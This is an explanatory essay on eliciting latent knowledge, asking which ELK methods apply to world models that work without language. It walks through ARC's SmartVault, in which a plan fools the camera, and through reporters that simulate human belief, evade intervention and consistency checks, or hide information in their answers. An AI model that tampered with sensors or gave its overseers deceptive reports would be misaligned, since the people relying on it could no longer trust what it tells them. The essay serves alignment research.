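# Which methods of eliciting latent knowledge carry over from language models to non-linguistic world models

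## The SmartVault, world models and what an elicitation method needs

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A model that has learned to predict the world may rely on facts that its predictions never show, and the problem is to get a truthful report of those facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem and introduced its central example.

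Researchers have since built and tested most of their methods on language models. Many AI systems predict without text. A robot, for example, may plan with a model that takes in camera frames and motor commands and forecasts what happens next. A learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually taking the agent's actions into account, is called a world model. ARC's own example was a world model, so applying the methods to such systems is partly a return to the original setting.

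### A diamond and a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and a large number of actuators that its owner does not know how to operate, so the owner trains an AI system to operate them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. Most action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond ends up safe. A second model learns to imitate those judgements. A search procedure then uses this model to rate the videos for many action sequences, and executes the sequence with the best-rated video.

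Suppose the search finds a sequence of actions that ends with the diamond gone and a false picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, and the prediction is correct, because that is what the camera will record. The plan gets a high rating and the SmartVault carries it out, without any part of the system malfunctioning. More cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because they may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault itself is already in a bad position.

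The proposed solution relies on information the predictor has but doesn't show. To forecast what the camera will record after the tampering, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. If the owner could ask it whether the video shows what is really in the room, and get an honest answer, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

Engineers call this arrangement model-based reinforcement learning. A system learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then uses the model to choose actions that score well. Christiano and colleagues use the phrase in their heading for the design. The predictor contains no language; it takes in frames and actions and outputs frames. Words enter only in the questions people ask and in the labels (known correct answers) they write to train whatever answers those questions.

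A commenter under ARC's announcement of the report put the set-up into symbols, none of which stands for a sentence. Let S be the set of states the world can be in, T the function that carries one state to the next, and Camera the function that turns a state into an image. Many states yield the same image, a real diamond and a good screen among them. The owner would like to apply a judgement H to the state itself. Having only the image, the owner guesses which state most likely lies behind it and judges that one. The predictor takes an action *a* and an image and returns an image, and it behaves like the chain

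Camera ∘ T ∘ *a* ∘ Camera⁻¹

which, from right to left, means going back from the image to a state, acting, letting the world move on, and taking a new picture. If the predictor is accurate, something in the middle of its computation should be standing in for the hidden state. The symbols do not tell anyone where to look for it.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first figuring out what is happening and then rendering it as video. They propose adding a second output branch, the reporter, which shares the first step with the predictor but answers questions instead of rendering video. To train the reporter, people label scenarios in which the AI operating the vault is so weak that a human can see everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in easy cases will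 also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two different reporters would pass that training. To describe them, the ARC report assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that point. The first reporter, the direct translator, answers from what the predictor represents as true. It could loop over the positions to find the diamond, then answer according to which of the human's values that position falls under.

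The human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a human who had watched the same footage would believe, and answers accordingly. In the scenario with a screen in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal. On the training scenarios, where people can see what happened, the two agree on every question and so have the same loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce). If the people who write the labels make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

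Ontology identification is the task of working out which parts of a model's internal description correspond to human concepts. Finding the rule that leads from "what is at (x, y, z)?" to "where is the diamond?" is a small example, and the rule is a short loop. The concern in the report is predictors whose internal variables don't correspond to human concepts so simply.

Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They accept that a model understands the question if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms. A model that has read a great deal of text might pass that test, but a predictor that has seen only vault footage has no human sentences to learn from, so the concept "diamond in the room" has to come from the examples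 people use to train the reporter.

### Reading a vector of numbers

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. In a world model one group of these numbers has a special role. It represents the situation at one moment, and the model computes the next such group from it. This vector is the latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two steps as an encoder h, which turns the observations and actions so far into a latent state zₜ, and a learned dynamics function f, which predicts the next one from the current state and action:

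ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Feeding each prediction back into f gives a latent rollout, a chain of imagined states that can run ahead without any new observation.

The entries in a latent state vector are unlabelled, and a property such as the position of a block may be spread over all of them. The usual tool for reading such a property is a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict it from the activations while the network stays fixed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate the idea with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. A camera captures an image of the living room, the network turns the image into activations, and a simple function maps the activations to the robot's place on a floor plan.

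The function has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the property itself. If a large network can recover the floor-plan position from the activations, that may show only that they preserve information from the camera image. Li and colleagues add another check: if an equally simple function can read the property from the raw input, the network being probed has not learned it. They also count interventions among the standard checks. An intervention changes the internal representation to see whether the output changes, since a property can be readable from the activations without affecting the output.

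The score for a numerical probe is often R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means that the probe is exactly right every time. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average, and on new data the value can fall below 0. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compresses each frame of a simulated task into 192 numbers. In the task, called Push-T, an agent pushes a block across a flat surface. A linear probe on those numbers predicts the block's angle with a correlation of 0.902, and a small neural network used as a probe reaches 0.990. Squaring the correlations gives R² values of roughly 0.81 and 0.98. The 192 numbers therefore contain the angle, but partly in a form that a weighted sum of them cannot pick up.

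Even a high probe score should be compared with a baseline. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train the same kind of probe on shuffled targets, so that every latent state is paired with the wrong answer, and report the real probe's error as a percentage of the baseline's.

### The kinds of world model in use

The idea of a world model dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality on which it can try out alternatives. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea from Craik to today's AI laboratories, where people still disagree about what such a model has to contain. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, also finds the term ambiguous, and separates models that predict future observations from models that predict a learned internal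 representation, and passive prediction from prediction that depends on an action. A few designs within these categories matter for elicitation.

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), is trained by reconstruction. It compresses its inputs into a latent state and rebuilds them from that state with a decoder. It is also trained to predict reward, the number that measures success at the task. A separate network learns to act from imagined sequences of latent states.

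TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) has no decoder. The researchers train its latent state to predict the next latent state, the reward and the expected total of future rewards. They chose this because forecasting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. The system plans by sampling action sequences and rolling them out in latent space.

Joint-embedding predictors forecast the encoded version of an observation, with no decoder and usually no reward. V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) learns from more than a million hours of internet video to fill in masked stretches of a clip in this encoded form. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version that takes actions as input planned grasping and placing for robot arms in two laboratories. The team trained the encoder without language and connected it to a language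 model only afterwards, for separate question-answering tests. LeWorldModel follows the same principle on a far smaller scale, with 15 million parameters, and learns from pixels and actions alone.

Video diffusion models produce pictures. Systems such as DIAMOND and GameNGen predict the next observation by removing noise, as the survey *World Models* (2026) explains. Some video models predict a compressed code and then decode it into frames, and *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) counts these among the models that predict observations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude generative video models from their study, which they consider conceptually very different from latent models, so results on one family may not hold for the other.

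The SmartVault's predictor outputs video, which makes it most similar to DreamerV3 and the diffusion models. TD-MPC2 and the joint-embedding predictors produce no video for the owner to watch unless someone trains a decoder afterwards, as Maes and colleagues did to inspect their model. A model without video output can still select a plan that spoofs the camera. LeWorldModel plans by choosing actions whose final predicted latent state is as close as possible to the encoding of a goal image. Its encoder sees one frame at a time, so a false picture that matches the goal image pixel for pixel has the same encoding, and an accurate predictor would give the spoofing plan a nearly perfect score. No probe on the final encoding could reveal that the diamond was missing, so any information the model had about this would have to be in earlier latent states or in the predictor's internal activations.

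Li and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for an internal representation that a simple function can map onto some state of the world. They note that well-known networks called world models do not necessarily contain such a representation.

### What a method has to be given

For a model without language, it is more useful to sort elicitation methods by what someone must supply before using them than by their architecture or ambition.

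a. *Inputs that state claims.* Some methods compare a claim with its denial. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, looks for a probe whose probabilities on a statement and on its negation sum to one. A language model accepts both versions as input. A camera frame asserts nothing, and it has no negation.

b. *Labels.* Probes and reporters need examples with known correct values. These can come from a person, an instrument or a simulator, and the origin matters. A person labels what the video seems to show. A simulator has the true state on record, which is why so many experiments on world models take place in simulation.

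c. *A known relation between inputs or time steps.* Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give a clean example. In a faithful model, encoding the present and predicting one step ahead must agree with letting the world take that step and encoding the result. Anyone with recorded observations and actions can check this without a single label. A relation of this kind can show that a model's states hang together over time, but it does not tell a person which part of the state is the diamond.

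d. *The power to edit a latent state and run the model on.* The experimenter changes the vector, lets the rollout continue and looks at what comes out. World models suit this well, since running forward from a given state is what they are for. The experimenter still needs access to the internals, and some readable output at the far end, such as a decoder, a reward prediction or another probe.

Many methods need more than one of these. For example, an edit needs a direction, which often comes from a probe trained on labels. Only the need for claims ties a method to language, or at least to inputs that can be true or false. The other needs are often easier to meet in a simulated world than in text, because nobody has a complete record of the facts that the text describes.

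### What "transfers" can mean

The claim that a method transfers to world models can mean any of three things, and evidence for one provides little support for the others. The weakest is that the procedure can be run on a world model at all. A linear probe can be run as is because it needs only vectors and a list of target values, but a method that depends on negated statements first needs a substitute for negation.

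A stronger claim is that the method finds the variable, meaning its readings match the truth on held-out examples. The Push-T probe meets this standard for the block's angle.

An elicitation method for the SmartVault must give truthful answers even where humans cannot check them. The Push-T result does not test this, because the camera has a clear view of the block, so a method that reports only what the picture shows would still be correct. A direct translator and a human simulator would both score perfectly on cases that people can label correctly, so accuracy on those cases cannot distinguish them. A test that could distinguish them needs situations where the picture does not match the facts, and an experimenter who knows the facts while the people writing the labels see only the picture.

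## Worst-case arguments about reporters that read a predictor

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator however the predictor worked internally. They looked for one on paper, through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, a possible predictor and human for which the method might fail. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that would score just as well in training. The builder can object that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would still find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder must propose another method.

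Almost every round uses the same test case, in which the predictor uses one Bayes net and the human uses another. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over the other nodes, and outputs what this implies for the second part of the video. A human labeler sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the values of the nodes in the human net, and answers each question from the relevant nodes.

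The Bayes net test case counts even though no one expects a trained network to be a tidy Bayes net, because the method is supposed to work for every predictor, and some predictor could reason this way about at least part of the world. The case doesn't depend on the training data. A node can stand for the voltage on a wire, and the observations are video frames, so a method's failure here also counts when the predictor is a world model without text. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the argument extends directly to richer probabilistic models, but less obviously to predictors that do not reason with probabilities. They also suggest that a method might keep working at larger sizes in messy networks than in Bayes nets. As a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to 10⁹ parameters might work for a realistic network of up to 10¹².

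Training the system with its reporter must also take only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip the method. Some of the counterexamples rely on this condition.

An appendix puts the arrangement in a form close to real world models. The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a latent state z by trying to predict and reconstruct data. It has three learned parts:

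- p(z | before, action), a forecast of the latent state from the earlier frames and the actions;
- p(z | before, action, after), a revised estimate once the later frames are known;
- p(after | z), which turns a latent state into later frames.

Training penalises the gap between the forecast and the revised estimate, and rewards latent states that lead to the right frames. DreamerV3 works on similar lines. The reporter takes z and a question, and its training minimises

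answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same answer loss, and the penalty decides between them.

### Better labels

One way to improve on easy labelled scenarios is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred discoverable weaknesses. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer therefore gets the label wrong.

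The breaker responds with a reporter that does the best possible inference in the human's Bayes net, like an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter answers correctly about the operator's tricks, but it still misses an attack that relies on physics the human's model lacks, such as corrupting memory through a property of transistors.

AI assistants could enlarge the human's model. However, training a network may take fewer resources to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling human science, in which case the predictor would stay ahead of the human's model under any practical resource limit. People could also adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model may have no node for diamonds, and then they could label only the observations.

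For a world model, a simulator that records the true state is an obvious source of labels. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) early 2022 prize competition proposed training reporters this way. ARC's *ELK prize results* argues that a wide range of realistic simulations would be very hard to build, and that a predictor trained only on them would perform worse than one trained on real data. If the predictor learns from both, a reporter that translates honestly in simulation may not do so on real data. These objections are weaker for a model that only ever runs inside its own training simulator, because the simulator already exists and the reporter doesn't have to transfer to real data.

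### Penalties on size, speed and late variables

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. A direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept, so it might be the smaller program, and a penalty on complexity might favour it. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model, while the size of the direct translator also depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding layers of physics between the human's concepts and the predictor's, starting with rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields. Even for a fixed question, such as how many people are in the room, each layer makes the translation longer without changing the human simulator, so the penalty eventually selects the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

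A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may involve many of them. But the direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do fresh inference in the human's net. This saving could grow with the size of the predictor. The breaker replies that the training questions may not require difficult inference. Some problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are practically impossible, but neither reporter could solve those, so they give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, and do not rule out that a clever dataset could make honest translation faster.

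The builder can also use the order in which the predictor computes things to tell the reporters apart. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspicious. The builder can penalize the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind the activations it reads. Suppose a robber puts up a false picture and takes the diamond, and much later the picture rips on camera. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator also needs the predictor to have worked out whether the picture rips.

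The breaker changes the story so that a very competent robber tampers with the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. When the robber tampers with the camera, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could stop computing as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would often finish before the direct translator, but would give the wrong answer in this case.

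Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalise a human simulator, which needs only the actions and the video, but not a direct translator, which depends on the details of one predictor's internals. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers when it is paired with any other. The description takes little space if the predictor is simple to specify, and even an enormous network can be. In a low-level model of physics, for example, a few laws govern a vast number of atoms.

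### Consistency across inputs

None of these penalties compares a reporter's answers on different inputs. Someone who compared them might notice that the reporter mentions tampering in one scenario but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. An appendix to the ARC report works through a subtler case with numbers.

A robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over a certain set of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond only looks safe. Let X be a property of the actions that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor represents this connection and gives tampering a 49% probability when X holds. The human can detect X but doesn't see why it matters, and so keeps the probability at 1%. Given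 X, the predictor therefore gives about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe, while the human gives about 2%.

The human simulator explains the predicted videos as a human would. Half of the videos show a safe diamond, and a human would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for them, so the simulator divides that 50% evenly between the two. Either explanation is enough by itself, so the simulator almost never reports both.

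| Given X | Tampering | Robber stopped | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | at most 0.5% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

The two events are independent in the direct translator's reports, while they are strongly anti-correlated in the human simulator's. Real events might not be independent, since a vault may have the resources for only one of them, but the human simulator's reports would still show a stronger negative correlation than the direct translator's. Penalising such correlations would therefore favour the direct translator. The predictor doesn't need to use language for this check, because the reporter only has to give the values of a few properties over many inputs.

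A bad reporter can learn to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers and searches for properties X, Y and Z such that human-style inference would produce a telltale correlation between Y and Z when X holds. It then shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the observations. To choose that direction, it has to find where the human's expectations about the observations are wrong. This seems to require running the huge predictor many times, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N, a model of size 2N could reveal many of the human's errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that direct translation requires.

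This reporter exists only as a rough sketch. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and think some check might still give direct translation a large computational advantage. Their more general reason for doubting these checks is that if consistency alone could settle the truth, nobody would need to assume that simple models that worked in the past will keep working.

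### The Game of Life, in cells and in objects

Christiano and colleagues wanted an example they could write out precisely, so they chose John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

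The people in this world can't see individual cells, only the total number of live cells in areas of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain changes in these totals with a short list of objects. An object of type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, so it is a glider. An E has size 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid. They label anything confusing "active" or "stable", and an active region emits a D on 2% of steps and an E on 0.1%. A person considers possible histories of such objects, discards those that don't fit the counts, and weighs the rest by their prior probability.

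The predictor has learned the real rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over complete cell-by-cell histories of the grid. The predictor discards the histories that contradict the counts so far and uses the remaining ones to predict the next counts.

Every question has the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" Write h for a history of cells and P(h) for the probability the predictor gives it. The direct translator answers with

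Σₕ P(h) × [1 if h has the object's cell pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0]

while the human simulator answers with

Σₕ P(h) × P_human(object there | the counts that h produces)

The human simulator uses only a history's counts, so two histories with the same counts contribute equally to its answer, even if one contains a real E and the other contains an unusual arrangement of cells that imitates it. The direct translator gives the two histories different values.

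To answer, the direct translator needs a table that gives the cell pattern for each object. A pattern of a million cells takes about a million entries, while the human's rule for the object can stay as short as "moves in a straight line at constant speed". Christiano and colleagues assume that the complexity of the human's model and the time needed for human inference both grow more slowly than the number of cells in the objects. With large enough objects, the direct translator is then longer and slower than the human simulator, so penalties on size and speed favour the human simulator. A few rules govern every cell, so the predictor itself stays simple to describe, and a bad reporter could also memorise it.

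The example's only language is the form of the question, which three numbers or codes could replace. It is also a best case in some respects, because everyone can say exactly which cell patterns the human's words refer to. But the counterexample needs large objects. For a five-cell glider the table is trivial, and the direct translator could easily need fewer resources than the other reporter. The growth rates are assumed, not measured or proved.

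### Letting the reporter define an intervention

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described a further counterexample for each winning approach.

Abram Demski's proposal uses the reporter to edit the predictor. Training goes through these steps:

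1. Take an input and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a different answer A ("What if the diamond had been gone?").
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter answer A.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, and let the person judge whether the answers are plausible together.

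If the reporter reads the variable that represents whether the diamond is present, changing that variable to "absent" should change everything that depends on the diamond being there. Later frames should show an empty pedestal, for example, unless something blocks the view. A human simulator reads the predicted video, which comes at the end of the computation, so changing what it reads should affect little else.

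The edit is easy to define if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables. In one counterexample, though, the predictor keeps a list of claims in an internal language, and each claim's position depends on the order in which the predictor arrived at them. The fact about the diamond then has no fixed location, so it is unclear what the smallest change should be. The same problem can arise without anything like language. A vision system that put each newly detected object in the next free slot would also store the diamond in different places on different inputs.

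A reporter that is non-local in this way can also pass the intervention test without reading anything about the diamond. Suppose it checks one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human simulator. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for a hypothetical, such as "the diamond is gone", and predicts what a person who assumed that hypothetical would say after seeing the same observations. Altering the signal can take a much smaller change than building a realistic world without the diamond, so the search for the smallest edit finds that change first. The reporter's later answers then all agree with the hypothetical, so it passes the test.

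A reporter needs considerable capacity to do this, because it has to decode the edit and contain a working model of human reasoning, which a linear probe cannot do. Restricting the reporter to a linear probe would block this counterexample, but it requires assuming that the predictor represents the diamond in a form that a linear probe can read. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability research. If a single neuron answers the question, finding it is fairly straightforward. It is harder when a human concept is a very complicated function of the internals, because a reporter is then flexible enough to produce the structure that people are looking for even if the network lacks it.

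### Continuity, gradual training and useful answers

Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change little when the world changes little. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera and halves that time on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft on the first nine and a safe diamond on the tenth. Training could penalize such jumps between nearby latent states.

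The penalty assumes that nearby latent states describe similar worlds. A predictor that stores sentences would violate this assumption, because adding the word "not" is a small edit that greatly changes a sentence's meaning. World models may be less exposed to that problem, but the Alignment Research Center also gives a physical example: a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later, so an honest reporter's answers would have to change abruptly too.

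In another proposal, developers train a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. A very simple predictor may be easiest to translate honestly, and small updates might then preserve the honesty. The counterexample again uses the Game of Life, where a predictor that forecasts with gliders could begin to give a small weight to a separate forecast in terms of cells. There may be no intermediate steps between the two kinds of forecast. An honest reporter would then need a complete second translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could change the reporter less. The resulting reporter might answer honestly or not, depending on how the predictor stores the relevant information.

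A popular group of proposals rewards a reporter if its answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The easiest way to cheat is to hide information in the wording of the answers. A reporter that can only output a position or a yes-or-no answer can't do this, because it has no wording to vary. But the harder counterexample doesn't depend on wording. Where people can't check what is true, a bad reporter can choose among the possible worlds that fit the video and encode the information in that choice.

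### How much the counterexamples prove

No strategy on these lists is safe in the worst case, even if the predictor was never trained on text. The worst-case arguments require that the predictor's variables differ from the human's and that the observations leave out part of what is going on, and both can be true of a world model that takes its input from a camera.

The arguments don't show how often training would produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would find. The counterexamples to penalties on size and speed also assume that direct translation is larger or slower than human simulation, which nobody had measured in a large network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues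 (2026) stress-tested related techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. They found none that performed reliably on all the challenges they studied, but this doesn't show how often a reporter on a video predictor would fail.

Christiano and colleagues say they would still use many of the ideas they had refuted if they had a powerful system and little time. They would train a varied set of reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat an action as dangerous if any reporter reported tampering. This works if only one reporter detects the problem, but it fails if training rewards some reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the rest.

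### Looking for the reason behind a correlation

By the end of 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a different approach, which looks for the reason behind a pattern in the predictor's outputs. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which ARC published that December, illustrates this with two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. Scientists who don't know the rules suspect that some object travels from A to B, and train a generative model that reproduces the pattern.

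Suppose the model fills a grid at random, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what A and B record. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no excess. A better argument adds a chain of events: a glider's five cells appear at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell; nothing gets in the way; and the glider passes A and then, 100 steps later, B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but forty times the independent estimate. To judge a new case, one checks whether these events happened in the model's simulation. The check needs no labelled gliders and no sentences, but it does need access to the model's internals and a correlation that people have already noticed.

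The same approach might distinguish a real diamond from a faked one, a task that the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes using a vault and a collection of cameras. If a new prediction shows the diamond for a reason that the usual explanation does not cover, the system flags it. However, it may also flag harmless novelties. In the Game of Life, for example, a "glider gun" is an arrangement of cells that emits gliders. These gliders are real, but the explanation found in training may not cover them, because it accounts for gliders as forming at random at the start. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a detector that rejects everything unusual would not solve the original problem. It suggests looking for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, but is unsure whether that would work.

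In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as doing better than random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and recording what happens. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which holds that an algorithm that exploits the network's structure should be able to estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent ARC account, reports that the principle has led to many concrete technical problems to work on. ARC's long-term aim, according to its executive director in *returning to arc*, is still to explain how networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. The theoretical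 work in the 2025 talk concerns simple layered networks with random initial weights, which have not yet learned anything about a world.

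## Theorems on what can be recovered without labels or language

Christiano and colleagues assumed almost nothing about the predictor, so a counterexample could give it any internal variables. Other theorists make stronger assumptions to prove what are called identifiability results. They fix a class of worlds and a training objective, and prove that a model which does perfectly on the objective must represent the world's true variables, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation or a reordering. If such a result applied to the SmartVault's predictor, part of ontology identification would be done before anyone trained a reporter.

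### Recovery up to a rotation

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method for joint-embedding models. The encoder receives pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training pulls the two encodings in each pair together and pushes the distribution of all encodings towards a standard Gaussian, which is a bell curve in every direction. Without the push towards a Gaussian, the encoder could match every pair by giving all observations the same encoding.

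Suppose independent variables drive the world, their statistics stay the same over time, and each variable changes by a predictable amount plus random noise. If the variables are also Gaussian and follow the linear rule given below, an encoder with the best possible score recovers all of them up to an unknown rotation or reflection. Among worlds that meet the first three conditions, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables.

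In symbols, z is the list of N true variables, g is the unknown process that turns them into an observation, f is the encoder, and h(z) = f(g(z)) is the encoding. One step of the Gaussian world is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state persists. Training minimises

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I)

This quantity is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it equals that value exactly when h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection).

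The proof depends on how fast different functions of a variable lose correlation with their past values. Any function of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between consecutive observations, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. A nonlinear encoding of the true variables therefore changes more between observations than a linear one, and gets a worse score. For non-Gaussian variables, the slowest-changing function always increases or always decreases with the variable but is not linear, so the encoding is no longer just a rotation of the true variables.

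Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when training stops short of the optimum. If the first term ends δ above its minimum and the encoding's covariance is ε away from the ideal, the average squared error, summed over all variables, is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11.

The rotation doesn't affect a planner that scores plans by distances in latent space, because it leaves those distances unchanged. Klindt and colleagues prove that such a planner chooses the same actions as one using the true variables. A system could therefore plan perfectly with a latent state whose individual numbers a person couldn't interpret. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also bounds how much worse a plan can get as training error grows, without showing that the model has recovered any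 particular variable.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theory holds up well in simulations that satisfy its assumptions. Klindt and colleagues generated Gaussian variables, scrambled them with a nonlinear function, and fitted a linear readout from the learned encoding to the original variables. R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. With 4,096 variables, it dropped to 0.663 when training used batches of 256 examples, but was 0.9994 with batches of 1,024.

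Klindt and colleagues then trained an encoder on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles were drawn from the Gaussian process, the linear readout reached an R² of 0.95. When the images came from recordings of a trained agent moving the arm, R² depended on the gap between paired frames. It was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other with consecutive frames, and 0.80 and 0.78 with a gap of eight frames. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian, the joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. They recommend training on data closer to a random walk, because a goal-directed agent visits only a narrow range of states.

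The theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as the world has variables. When the researchers gave the encoder fewer outputs, it kept some variables nearly intact and recovered the others poorly, and they leave open which ones it keeps. If the diamond's location were among those lost, no probe on the encoding could find it. The theorem also covers only an encoder without a learned predictor, whereas LeWorldModel and similar systems have one. Adding a predictor made almost no difference in a test with eight variables (R² of 0.989 without one, 0.987 with a linear one, 0.988 with a small neural network). For the neural network, this is only an experimental finding, because a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted encoding.

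A more basic obstacle for the SmartVault is that an encoder of single frames gives a perfect picture of the diamond the same encoding as the diamond itself, so it cannot reach the optimum that the theorem describes.

### Using actions to separate the variables

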